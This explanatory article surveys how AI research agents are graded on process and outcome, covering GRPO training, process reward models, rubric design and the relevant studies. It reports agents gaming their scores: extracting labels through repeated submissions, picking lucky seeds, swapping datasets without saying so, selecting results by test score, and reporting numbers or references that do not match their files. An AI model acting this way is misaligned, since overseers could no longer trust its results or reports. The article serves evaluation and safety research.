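# Grading AI research agents on process and outcome: expert rubrics, measured results and their use in training

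## Research agents, their records and the two kinds of grade

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research over many steps, using tools such as a code runner or web search. At its centre, a language model writes text, and surrounding software turns some of that text into actions, such as running a script or opening a web page, and feeds the results back to the model. People grade these agents to compare them, find their faults and train better ones. They can grade the result an agent reached or how it did the work, and an agent can score well on one and badly on the other.

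The term "research agent" covers several kinds of system. In machine learning, *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) sets out to train agents that modify code, run experiments and revise their solutions based on the results. Other research agents search, read and write a report without running experiments. Software agents, which repair or extend existing programs, are closely related, and much of the evidence about grading comes from them.

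In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent for about ten weeks while it designed an image-recognition network. It used roughly 2,400 GPU hours and tried about a hundred ideas, one at a time. On each pass, the agent read its research log, proposed a single change, wrote down the motivation and budget, submitted the experiment and stopped. When the job finished, it recorded the accuracy, kept the change if it beat the best design so far, and otherwise reverted it. They attribute most of the agent's preference for small, safe changes to this keep-or-revert rule. They also judge that the workflow mattered at least as much as the model's ability, though they studied only one run of one agent.

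The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a similar agent called autoresearch. According to Fortune (2026), the agent has a metric to improve, a fixed time limit for each experiment, and a plain text file of instructions on what to do, what not to change and when to stop.

### An example task and its record

Take an invented task of the same sort. A team asks an agent to raise the accuracy of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, within a fixed compute budget. The team also has house rules:

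- The agent must run the unchanged classifier first, because without that baseline nobody can tell how much a later change helped.
- It must log a hypothesis before each experiment, so that it cannot invent the reason for a change after seeing the result.
- It may use the test set once, at the end. The test set is a batch of pictures held back to measure the finished classifier, and an agent that keeps checking it and keeps whatever scores best will end up with a flattering number.

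The trajectory is the full record of what the agent wrote, what actions it took and what its tools returned during one run. Here it would include the log entries, code edits, commands, training curves and error messages. It would usually also include the reasoning the model writes out before it acts, which many papers call chain of thought.

An agent's account of its result is separate from the result itself. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Likewise, in the classifier task, the agent may report an accuracy in its final message that the saved classifier does not reach. For this reason, the agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026)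 read their scores from an evaluator outside their control.

### Outcome metrics, process grades, rubrics and judges

An outcome metric is a number measured from the result of a run, such as test accuracy or, for a software agent, the share of tests passed. A process grade scores how the agent did the work, separately from the result. In the example, final accuracy is the outcome metric. A process grade would cover whether the agent ran a baseline, logged its hypotheses in time and did not use the test set until the end.

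A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring work. Each criterion, such as "the agent ran the unmodified classifier before changing it", is met, partly met or not met. The judge is the language model that applies the rubric to a trajectory or to its products. Some papers call it a verifier or a grader.

The choice of what to grade is separate from the choice of who or what grades it. A short script could grade process by comparing the time of each log entry with the time the experiment started, and a judge with a rubric can grade a finished report without seeing how the agent produced it. Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it tends to reject valid work that does not match the expected pattern. Models can grade open-ended work, but their verdicts vary between runs and need checking against human experts, who are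 slow and expensive.

Research is hard to grade in any of these ways. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026), which describes a system that runs deep-learning experiments around the clock, notes that software agents have fixed benchmarks, while the "correct" next experiment for a research agent is undefined. A process grade for research therefore depends on an expert's view of good practice.

### How a grade trains an agent

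Reinforcement learning (RL) uses grades to train a model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. In RL, the model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task and receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the tokens in high-reward attempts more probable and those in low-reward attempts less probable.

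The algorithm needs a baseline to compare each reward against, because an accuracy of 81% might be excellent on one task and poor on another. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains another model of comparable size to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces that model with the average reward of several attempts at the same task and takes much less computation.

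Suppose the agent makes four runs at the classifier task, and suppose for simplicity that the reward is just the final accuracy in percentage points. The runs score 87, 81, 79 and 73. Their average is 80, so subtracting it leaves +7, +1, −1 and −7. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group, a measure of how spread out the rewards are, which here is 5:

advantage = (reward of the run − average of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

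The advantages are +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Training reinforces the two runs above the average, the first much more strongly, and makes the other two less likely. Advantages depend only on differences within the group, so the run that scored 81 would have a negative advantage in a group that averaged more than 81. If all four runs had scored 81, the model would learn nothing from them.

The full method also caps how much the model can gain from changing a token's probability in one update, and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64 attempts per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's later report on training models to reason, used groups of 16.

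In the ordinary form of GRPO, every token of a run shares the same advantage. If the run that scored 87 skipped the baseline and consulted the test set nine times, those steps receive the same +1.4 as the good idea. Even if the run that scored 73 kept a perfect log, training discourages its log entries along with everything else. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a version that gives a reward at the end of each reasoning step and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards from that point on. With a small model, this version did better than the ordinary form on two mathematics benchmarks.

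### Where the distinction came from

The case for grading process predates research agents of this kind. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) made it in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, written for Ought, a research organisation then working on automated literature review. They pointed out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, since there was no record of similar telescopes to go by. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted AI systems that people could trust on the same grounds, built from steps that each make sense on their own.

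They gave two reasons. Some tasks, such as policy advice or forecasts over decades, take so long to show results that there is no outcome to train on. And a capable enough system trained on an outcome measure will eventually find ways to raise the measure without doing what its trainers wanted. They conceded that training the whole system on any one metric could almost always improve its results on that metric, and that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing.

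Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind made the first careful comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used grade-school word problems, whose answers are whole numbers that a program can check. For process feedback, they trained a language model to imitate full solutions written by people. For outcome feedback, they had the model produce its own solutions and trained it on those that reached the right number. They also trained reward models, which score solutions, and used them to pick the best of 96 attempts or to guide training. Human annotators then checked solutions with correct answers for faulty steps.

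| Training method | How the final solution was picked | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| RL on final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| RL on the reward model's scores | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

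The two approaches scored nearly the same on final answers, and the outcome approach needed far less human labelling, but they differed in the quality of their reasoning. One solution from a model trained on outcomes reached the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for faulty steps are noisy, though. The 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% if both annotators had to object, or as high as 31.7% if only one did.

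The reward model in the last row of the table had learned only from final answers, but its scores agreed with human labels of the individual steps 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warned that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers.

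*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The team used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies those chances to score the solution. Selecting the highest-scoring of many attempts at each problem gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the same method reached 72.9%, against 63.8% with a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% with a simple majority vote.

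Those two reward models were trained on different data, so the team ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large process model instead of humans to label them. Process labels produced the better reward model at every quantity of data. Lightman and colleagues thought the amount of data explained the previous year's near tie, since a little process labelling does about as well as a lot of outcome labelling. They left open how far these results hold outside mathematics.

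### What each side expected

Those who favour process grades expect them to reward sound work that others can check. Labelling each step shows where a solution went wrong, which a wrong final answer does not. Lightman and colleagues also thought the method safer, because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed and does not treat a good result as proof of good conduct. In the classifier task, an agent trained this way should produce an accuracy figure that the team can believe and a log that explains it.

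People who favour grading on outcomes expect the agent to find better methods than its graders know. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give the example of an expert who judges a scientist agent's proposed experiment before anyone has run it. They argue that an agent trained on such judgements cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They would instead base rewards on measured results, such as the strength of a new material. DeepSeek similarly hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit what a model explores, so it trained one with rewards only for correct answers and a required format (*DeepSeek-R1*). The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

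DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in that project and given them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that in general reasoning it is hard to define a step and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Grading steps is even harder with agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers who extended process reward models to agents had to estimate an action's worth from how the run turned out, which makes the process grade depend on the outcome.

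Much of the disagreement is about whether there is a trustworthy metric. Uesato and colleagues proposed grading outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists and grading process elsewhere. In the classifier task, final accuracy is a fairly reliable measure if the agent doesn't misuse the test set. It may be incomplete if the team wants more than an accurate classifier.

### Grading to evaluate and grading to train

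Grading an agent only to evaluate it does not change the agent. If the judge gives too much credit for long log entries, the scores are somewhat wrong, and someone who reads the trajectories may notice. When the grade is used in training, the algorithm adjusts the agent to raise it, so the agent learns to write longer log entries. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

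Advice about grading for evaluation does not automatically apply to grading for training. Anthropic's advice on evaluation is to grade what an agent produced, not the path it took, because rigid tests may fail agents that found a valid route the designers had not thought of. The OpenAI result is also about evaluation. Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to choose among finished solutions and never used it to train the model that wrote them, so their figures cannot show whether the grades would stay reliable once a model began adapting to them.

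*VeriGate* (2026), which proposes a way to combine step grades with checks on the final answer, warns that policies trained directly on process reward models can exploit systematic flaws in them without reasoning any better. *DeepSeekMath* adds that as the policy changes, an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise it. The remedy it tried was to keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest output, mixed with a tenth of the older data.

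The amount of training probably matters too. Uesato and colleagues trained against learned reward models for five rounds and got better reasoning than from training on final answers alone. DeepSeek trained on correct answers for 10,400 steps without learned reward models for either outcomes or process, because it had seen models exploit such reward models in large-scale training. It later used learned reward models for general tasks that no rule could check, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

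## What outcome metrics miss in research work

A good number at the end of a research run can mislead in three ways, which a leaderboard doesn't distinguish. The result may be false, as in the classifier task, where the agent reports 87% accuracy because it trained on the test pictures. It may be true for these pictures but fail to generalise to the next batch. Or it may be correct, but the agent guessed or recalled the answer without support from its own experiments.

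### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on a problem that the company chose because it has a single, objective measure of success. The problem is weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

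PGR = (strong model trained by the weak teacher − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 hours. Each had a private workspace with no answer labels, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a remote server that returned the PGR for any predictions it submitted. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, and their work cost about $18,000.

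They also gamed the score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the experiment, describe several methods:

- **Shortcuts in the data.** On mathematics problems, the most common answer was usually right, so one agent told the strong model to choose it and skipped the teacher altogether. On coding problems, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of those groups were more often correct.
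- **Running the code.** When the task was to predict whether a program was correct, agents wrote tests, ran the program and read off the answer.
- **Picking lucky seeds.** A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run. One agent trained with many seeds, kept the model that scored best on the test set, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.
- **Extracting labels.** An agent can submit the same predictions twice with one answer flipped, and the higher PGR reveals the correct label. Agents did this for the five examples they were least certain about.

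The researchers had worked hard to make the tests difficult to game, but none of them predicted these hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic detected the hacks and disqualified the entries.

Extracted labels and lucky seeds inflate the PGR. Running the code gives correct predictions, but researchers learn nothing from it about weak supervision, which matters most where answers can't be checked by running code. The PGR can't distinguish these entries from honest ones, so someone has to look at what the agent did.

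Anthropic then tested whether the legitimate methods worked on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The second method it tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 using the company's production training system produced a half-point gain, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's summary calls the method in that last trial the agents' most effective, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78 on the chat data. The trial therefore does not show how the 0.97 method would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the larger model's own judgements was too crude, and they tried only one. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the models and data they worked with.

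In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner changed the measurement. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. For each kind, the agents optimised three to five benchmarks. The score was a geometric mean, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved got zero. The team also hid a further benchmark from the agents.

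The top methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the results did not generalise. A monitor that read all 1,601 trajectories found cheating in 39, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Anthropic is confident in the monitor because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

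### What a finished paper hides

Much research has no score like PGR, so reviewers judge the paper instead. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out a research project and write it up. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have been in either system's training data.

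To test for data leakage, meaning the use of test data in building the model, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method without leakage should then score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs, after replacing the dataset it had been given with a subset or with data it had made itself. Its papers did not always mention the substitution, so a reader could have mistaken the result for a perfect score on the named benchmark.

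In a second test, the researchers looked for post-hoc selection, the practice of running many experiments and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test set. They ranked five candidate experiments by training and validation results, then reversed the test scores so that the strongest candidate had the worst one. A system that ignored the test scores would have kept its preferences. Instead, the share of trials in which The AI Scientist v2 picked the top candidate fell from 82% to 31.5%, while the share in which it picked the weakest, which now had the best test score, rose from zero to 49%. Agent Laboratory shifted less, picking the top candidate in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%.

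The team also offered the systems two equally valid metrics and arranged the noise so that one looked better. They found no sign that either system deliberately chose the better-looking one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the prompt listed first.

Luo and colleagues then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether a project contained a particular fault. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. They tested each fault on 200 cases, half of them faulty, so guessing would be right half the time.

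| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code | Clean projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

The judge's accuracy on leakage, meaning the share of all its verdicts that were right, rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. The lower figure, from when the judge had only the paper, is about what random guessing would give. The share of leaking projects it caught rose from 47% to 83%.

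These figures probably overstate how well the judge would detect faults in practice. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' real output, so the researchers inserted them by hand, and each prompt told the judge which fault to look for. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30% of clean projects.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of reviewer on a larger set of papers. Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, wrote 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science. An automated reviewer from Stanford scored the papers without access to the code or logs. The three agents then reviewed every paper with that access, and finally the researchers inspected everything themselves.

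When the reviewer saw only the paper, Claude Code averaged 5.45 out of 10. The same reviewer gave human submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, a weighted average of 5.42. When the reviewer could also see the artefacts, the scores of all three agents fell, by 0.85 for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. The researchers judged that none of the agents' papers would meet the standard of a top conference.

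| What the researchers found on inspection | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported results or settings did not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabricated or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claim | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The drop in scores does not measure only the value of the artefacts, because the reviewers also changed. The Stanford reviewer was weak even on human work, separating accepted from rejected ICLR papers by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers. The inspection is stronger evidence, because a number that disagrees with the results file is wrong whoever reviews it. Readers can look up the references themselves, but they need the results file to detect a wrong number.

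Honest reporting isn't enough to make a paper sound. Codex had by far the fewest mismatches, but two-fifths of its papers rested on too little evidence, often because it had framed them as pilot studies.

Reviewers who know the question well can see more in a paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions, with six days, $3,000 in model credits and separate funds for computing. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

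The reviewers could see the main faults without logs. One paper used a handful of traits that looked hand-picked. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no usable signal existed.

The logs helped show how the papers had gone wrong. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model credits unused. When automated reviewers objected to the design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the study.

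Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when tests failed, and they caught five cases of a helper agent inventing or misreporting results. Someone grading for honesty would have given high marks to work that the experts rejected.

The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written both, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

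### Right answers that the evidence did not produce

An agent can also honestly report a correct answer that it didn't get from its data. Zhang and Li (2026) tested this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with 18 questions about single-cell biology, each with its own dataset. They made altered copies of the data in which the evidence for the answer was missing or supported a different answer, and ran the same agents on every version.

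Agents built on Claude answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. Zhang and Li then counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted when the evidence was removed and followed the evidence when it was reversed. By that measure, accuracy was 41%.

In one run, researchers deleted from the data the gene that identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, and then asked the agent to name that gene. The agent wrote that the gene was not in the list, then chose it anyway as "the only option left". The benchmark gave it full marks. When the researchers hid the gene names on ten tasks, the share of runs in which agents followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, which suggests that the agents' prior knowledge had been competing with the data.

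Recalling a correct answer is not a fault in itself, but recall alone cannot answer new research questions, because nobody has written down the answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI scientists that reach correct answers by wrong mechanisms, adds that an agent with the wrong mechanism cannot predict where its claim stops holding.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for the same weakness in agents' trajectories. They ran agents more than 25,000 times across eight scientific domains and used a language model to label the steps in the agents' reasoning. In 68% of the labelled trajectories, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. The agent revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

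Agents ignored evidence most often on procedural tasks such as molecular simulation, where they also tended to succeed. They did so in 82% of trajectories on these tasks, compared with 60% on tasks that required testing hypotheses. An agent can therefore use evidence poorly and still get a good result. A criterion requiring careful use of evidence could also lower the scores of many runs that did a routine job well. The agents used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may differ for current ones.

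Agents outside science can also succeed without following sound procedure. In tests of general-purpose agents, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found that 27% to 78% of successful runs involved a violation, such as breaking a policy or stating something the agent had not observed.

### Better process grades or better metrics

Process grading is most likely to catch problems when the results are false. A judge can use the logs and code to see whether an agent trained on test data, swapped the dataset or reported only the best of many seeds, and can compare each number in the paper with the file it came from.

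Process grading is less able to catch results that do not generalise. A judge can check whether the agent tried its method on a second dataset, and an expert may spot a reason for doubt. The method that failed on code in Anthropic's experiment relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. Someone who knew that could have predicted trouble, but a measurement was needed to confirm it.

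Luck is harder still to detect, and Zhang and Li prove why. For any trajectory and its answer, one can describe two agents that would produce exactly that trajectory on the original data, only one of which would change its answer if the evidence changed. A judge that reads only that run must give both agents the same grade, because the text is identical. It can still catch blatant cases, like the agent that noted the missing gene, but it cannot certify that an answer came from the evidence.

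Someone who favours outcome metrics can reply that better measurement would fix many of these failures. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents tried to reduce an error score on Quran recitation data. One run reached 0.045 on the data it could optimise but 0.588 on held-back data, mostly because of mistakes about when to abstain. The gap was below 0.08 in the other four runs. The held-back score was enough to reveal the bad run without anyone grading its trajectory.

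Similarly, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) gave research agents access to validation data and told them to maximise their validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than the score on separate held-out data. Even Zhang and Li's test for luck is an outcome metric of a kind, since it compares only the answers an agent gives to different versions of the data.

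Held-out data is useful, but only while agents cannot learn from it. Anthropic's agents never saw the test labels, but they could score their work as often as they liked, which let them tune it to the test set. New data also doesn't expose every shortcut. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the mathematics and coding datasets also passed tests on harder or differently sourced problems, because the same patterns held there. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) combines a hidden test set with an audit of every transcript, but still calls the test score an imperfect verifier of scientific progress, because an agent can raise it with a dubious method.

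Some research also has nothing suitable to hold out for testing. Kirgis and colleagues could not have replaced their reviewers with a hidden test set, because the agents had to decide themselves what evidence would answer the question.

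## Writing a rubric for research method and reasoning

Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers could see what was wrong with the agents' papers because they had worked on the same questions. A rubric records that kind of judgement before the agent starts, so that a judge can apply it to hundreds of runs. To write one, someone has to find out from an expert what standard they apply, split it into criteria, choose a scale and weights, decide which failures should cancel credit earned on the other criteria, and then correct the draft against real runs.

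### Drawing the standard out of an expert

The simplest way to write a rubric is to ask scientists what would count as success. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and to say what a submission would have to achieve to succeed. Claude Opus 5 drafted a task description and rubrics from the answers, and the scientists corrected the drafts line by line.

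Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, a benchmark for agents that search and write reports. They did not use language models for drafting because they worried that people who start from a machine's draft become anchored to it. One person wrote a question and its criteria, a second criticised them until the two agreed, and a third did a final review. The benchmark has 101 questions and 2,593 criteria and took more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours per question. The writers had technical training and worked in familiar areas, but they were not specialists in each question.

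A published paper can also supply the standard. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and one of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric. For each of the 40 tasks in *ResearchClawBench* (2026), which span ten fields, experts picked a paper and wrote criteria around its main results. They hid the paper from the agent but supplied the raw data and related literature. Human researchers then reproduced the results from the same materials to confirm that every criterion was achievable.

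*ResearchClawBench* gives 50 points out of 100 for evidence as strong as the hidden paper's, which leaves room for an agent to do better. The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5. But a rubric built around one paper may penalise a sound alternative. Across 280 runs, one of the main types of failure was an experimental design that differed from the paper's, for example in its baseline or data processing. Some of those differences may have been reasonable.

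### From a standard to criteria

Suppose the expert in the classifier task wants the agent to be rigorous. "The experiments were rigorous" is a poor criterion, because two judges can read the same logs and disagree, with no way to decide who is right. "The logs show a run of the unmodified classifier before the first code change" is much better, because a judge can check the logs for that run.

Many of the scientists' corrections in *Into the Unknown* replaced vague criteria with specific ones. One draft required a new method to beat its rivals on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The revised rubric requires it to win on at least four. To win, the method must be at least twice as efficient with its measurements, and its error must be at least one standard deviation below both rivals' for most of the budgets tested. Another draft used the term "degenerate collapse" without explaining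 it. The revision gives the setting at which the new method should reduce to an existing one, and requires the two to agree to within 0.001.

Writing a checkable criterion often requires knowing the material. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write criteria for patches (proposed code changes). When the model saw only the bug report, it wrote that a patch should modify the file containing certain logic, but when it could also search the code, it named the file and the class.

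Each criterion should also cover only one thing. If a criterion combines running a baseline with reporting results from several seeds, the judge has no clear verdict for an agent that did only one. *PaperBench* avoids this by dividing each replication into a tree of smaller and smaller parts, until each leaf is one outcome that a judge can check. Its 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total. The judge grades only the leaves, and each branch above takes the weighted average of the scores below it, so an agent that replicates half of a paper gets credit for that half.

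Some graders avoid this work by scoring every project on the same general dimensions. *MLR-Bench* (2025), for example, has judges score machine-learning research on dimensions such as soundness, clarity and significance. This approach doesn't need an expert for each task, but it can reward polish. The seven agents in *ResearchClawBench* scored between 72 and 76 out of 100 for professionalism, while none averaged above 21.5 on the rubric's specific criteria. The general scores correlated only weakly with the rubric scores.

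Criteria can be too specific as well. In *Into the Unknown*, scientists revised a criterion that required a subsection on computing costs so that it required only a paragraph. They also broadened a criterion that accepted motivation only from one narrow literature, so that a good idea from physics or applied mathematics would count.

### Scale, weights and gates

The simplest scale is met or not met. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also supports ordered levels and unordered categories. *ARISE* (2025), a system that writes survey papers, uses a scale from 1 to 5 and describes what each score means for every criterion. More levels can capture finer differences between runs, but Sharma and colleagues found that judges agreed with people less often when "partly met" was an option. A writer who can't describe what "partly met" would look like is probably better off leaving it out.

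Partial credit is useful when progress comes in degrees. One task in *Into the Unknown* was to reduce the number of random probes needed to train a model of atomic forces. The draft rubric required a fivefold reduction. The scientist kept that requirement for full credit but allowed partial credit for twofold and threefold reductions, so that a modest improvement would score higher than a failed implementation.

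Weights say how much each criterion matters. Sharma and colleagues use whole numbers from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory, and the others are optional. They compute the score as follows:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) over all criteria ÷ sum of the positive weights

Each criterion gets a verdict of 1 if it is met, 0.5 if partly met and 0 if not met. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so "met" means the fault is present and the weight comes off the total.

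For the classifier task, the team's rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Met when | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline reproduced | The logs show a run of the unmodified classifier before the first change, within one percentage point of the accuracy the team had recorded | 2 |
| Hypothesis logged before each experiment | Every experiment has an earlier log entry naming the change and its expected effect | 1 |
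| Several random seeds reported | The report gives the average and spread of validation accuracy over at least three seeds, and the logs contain all of those runs | 2 |
| Test set used once | The trajectory shows one evaluation on the test set, after the last change to the classifier | 3, and a gate |
| Failed attempts reported | The report lists every experiment that did not improve the classifier | 2 |

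Validation accuracy is measured on images outside the training and test sets, and the agent may check it as often as it likes. The rubric gives no credit for high accuracy because the outcome metric already measures that.

Suppose an agent reproduces the baseline, logs only some of its hypotheses in time, reports a single seed, uses the test set once and lists its failures. It earns 2 + 0.5 + 0 + 3 + 2 = 7.5 out of 10, a score of 0.75.

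Suppose the team adds a fault with a weight of −2: "The report gives a cause for an improvement that no experiment tested." If the same agent commits it, the score falls to (7.5 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.55. The divisor stays at 10 because only positive weights count towards it. The score therefore cannot exceed 1, but enough faults can push it below zero.

Negative criteria should not repeat positive ones in reverse. *SERPO* (2026) warns against such "negative mirrors" in its instructions to a model writing rubrics for scholarly questions. If the team's rubric gave 2 points for running the baseline and the team added "the agent did not run the baseline" at −2, an agent that skipped the baseline would lose four points for one omission.

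A gate is a criterion that cancels the whole reward if the agent fails it. With weights alone, an agent can offset a serious fault by meeting enough minor criteria. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60% may mean that an answer lacks polish or that it has a dangerous gap. The run that reached 87% accuracy in the earlier example had skipped the baseline and consulted the test set nine times. If it met the other three criteria, it would score 0.5 without the gate and zero with it.

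Any run that fails the gated criterion scores zero, so every run that passes the gate receives the full weight of 3. An agent that left the test set alone until the end but did nothing else right would score 0.3. A team that finds this too generous could lower the weight and keep the gate.

Gates should be few and easy to check, because one wrong verdict on a gate cancels an otherwise good grade. Test-set use is a good gate because it is usually visible in the commands the agent ran, but "the reasoning was sound" is too hard to check.

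### Trying the draft on real runs

The writer can find many mistakes in a draft rubric by applying it to finished runs. The expert grades a few good and bad runs without the rubric, and then the judge grades them with it. Where the two disagree, a criterion may be ambiguous, a weight may be wrong, or the expert may care about something the rubric omits.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) automates this step. A judge first applies a general rubric to runs whose correct labels are known. A language model then receives the rubric, the runs that the judge got wrong and their correct labels, and proposes a revision. After several rounds, the method keeps the version that agrees best with the labels on a separate set of runs, because a rubric can overfit the runs used to correct it. That version is frozen before it grades anything new.

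Trial runs also reveal criteria that every agent meets. *SERPO* tells its rubric writer to leave these out because they cannot separate good answers from weaker ones. In GRPO training, such a criterion adds the same amount to every reward in the group, which leaves the advantages unchanged. A team may still want to keep it in case the agent later stops meeting it.

Experts can catch other mistakes by reading the draft. The scientists working on *Into the Unknown* made 112 edits to the task descriptions and rubrics. One corrected a claim that a software package already contained the two methods the agent had to compare against. Another required an agent that repairs a simulation failing under certain conditions to show in its logs that the simulation still works where it worked before. A third removed an alternative that would have let an agent pass by reporting effect sizes without showing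 that a result exceeded its uncertainty.

### Fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee et al., October 2026) contains 15 problems from 10 scientists in quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and related fields. About half are exploratory and have no single metric to optimise, such as finding where a theory stops matching simulations.

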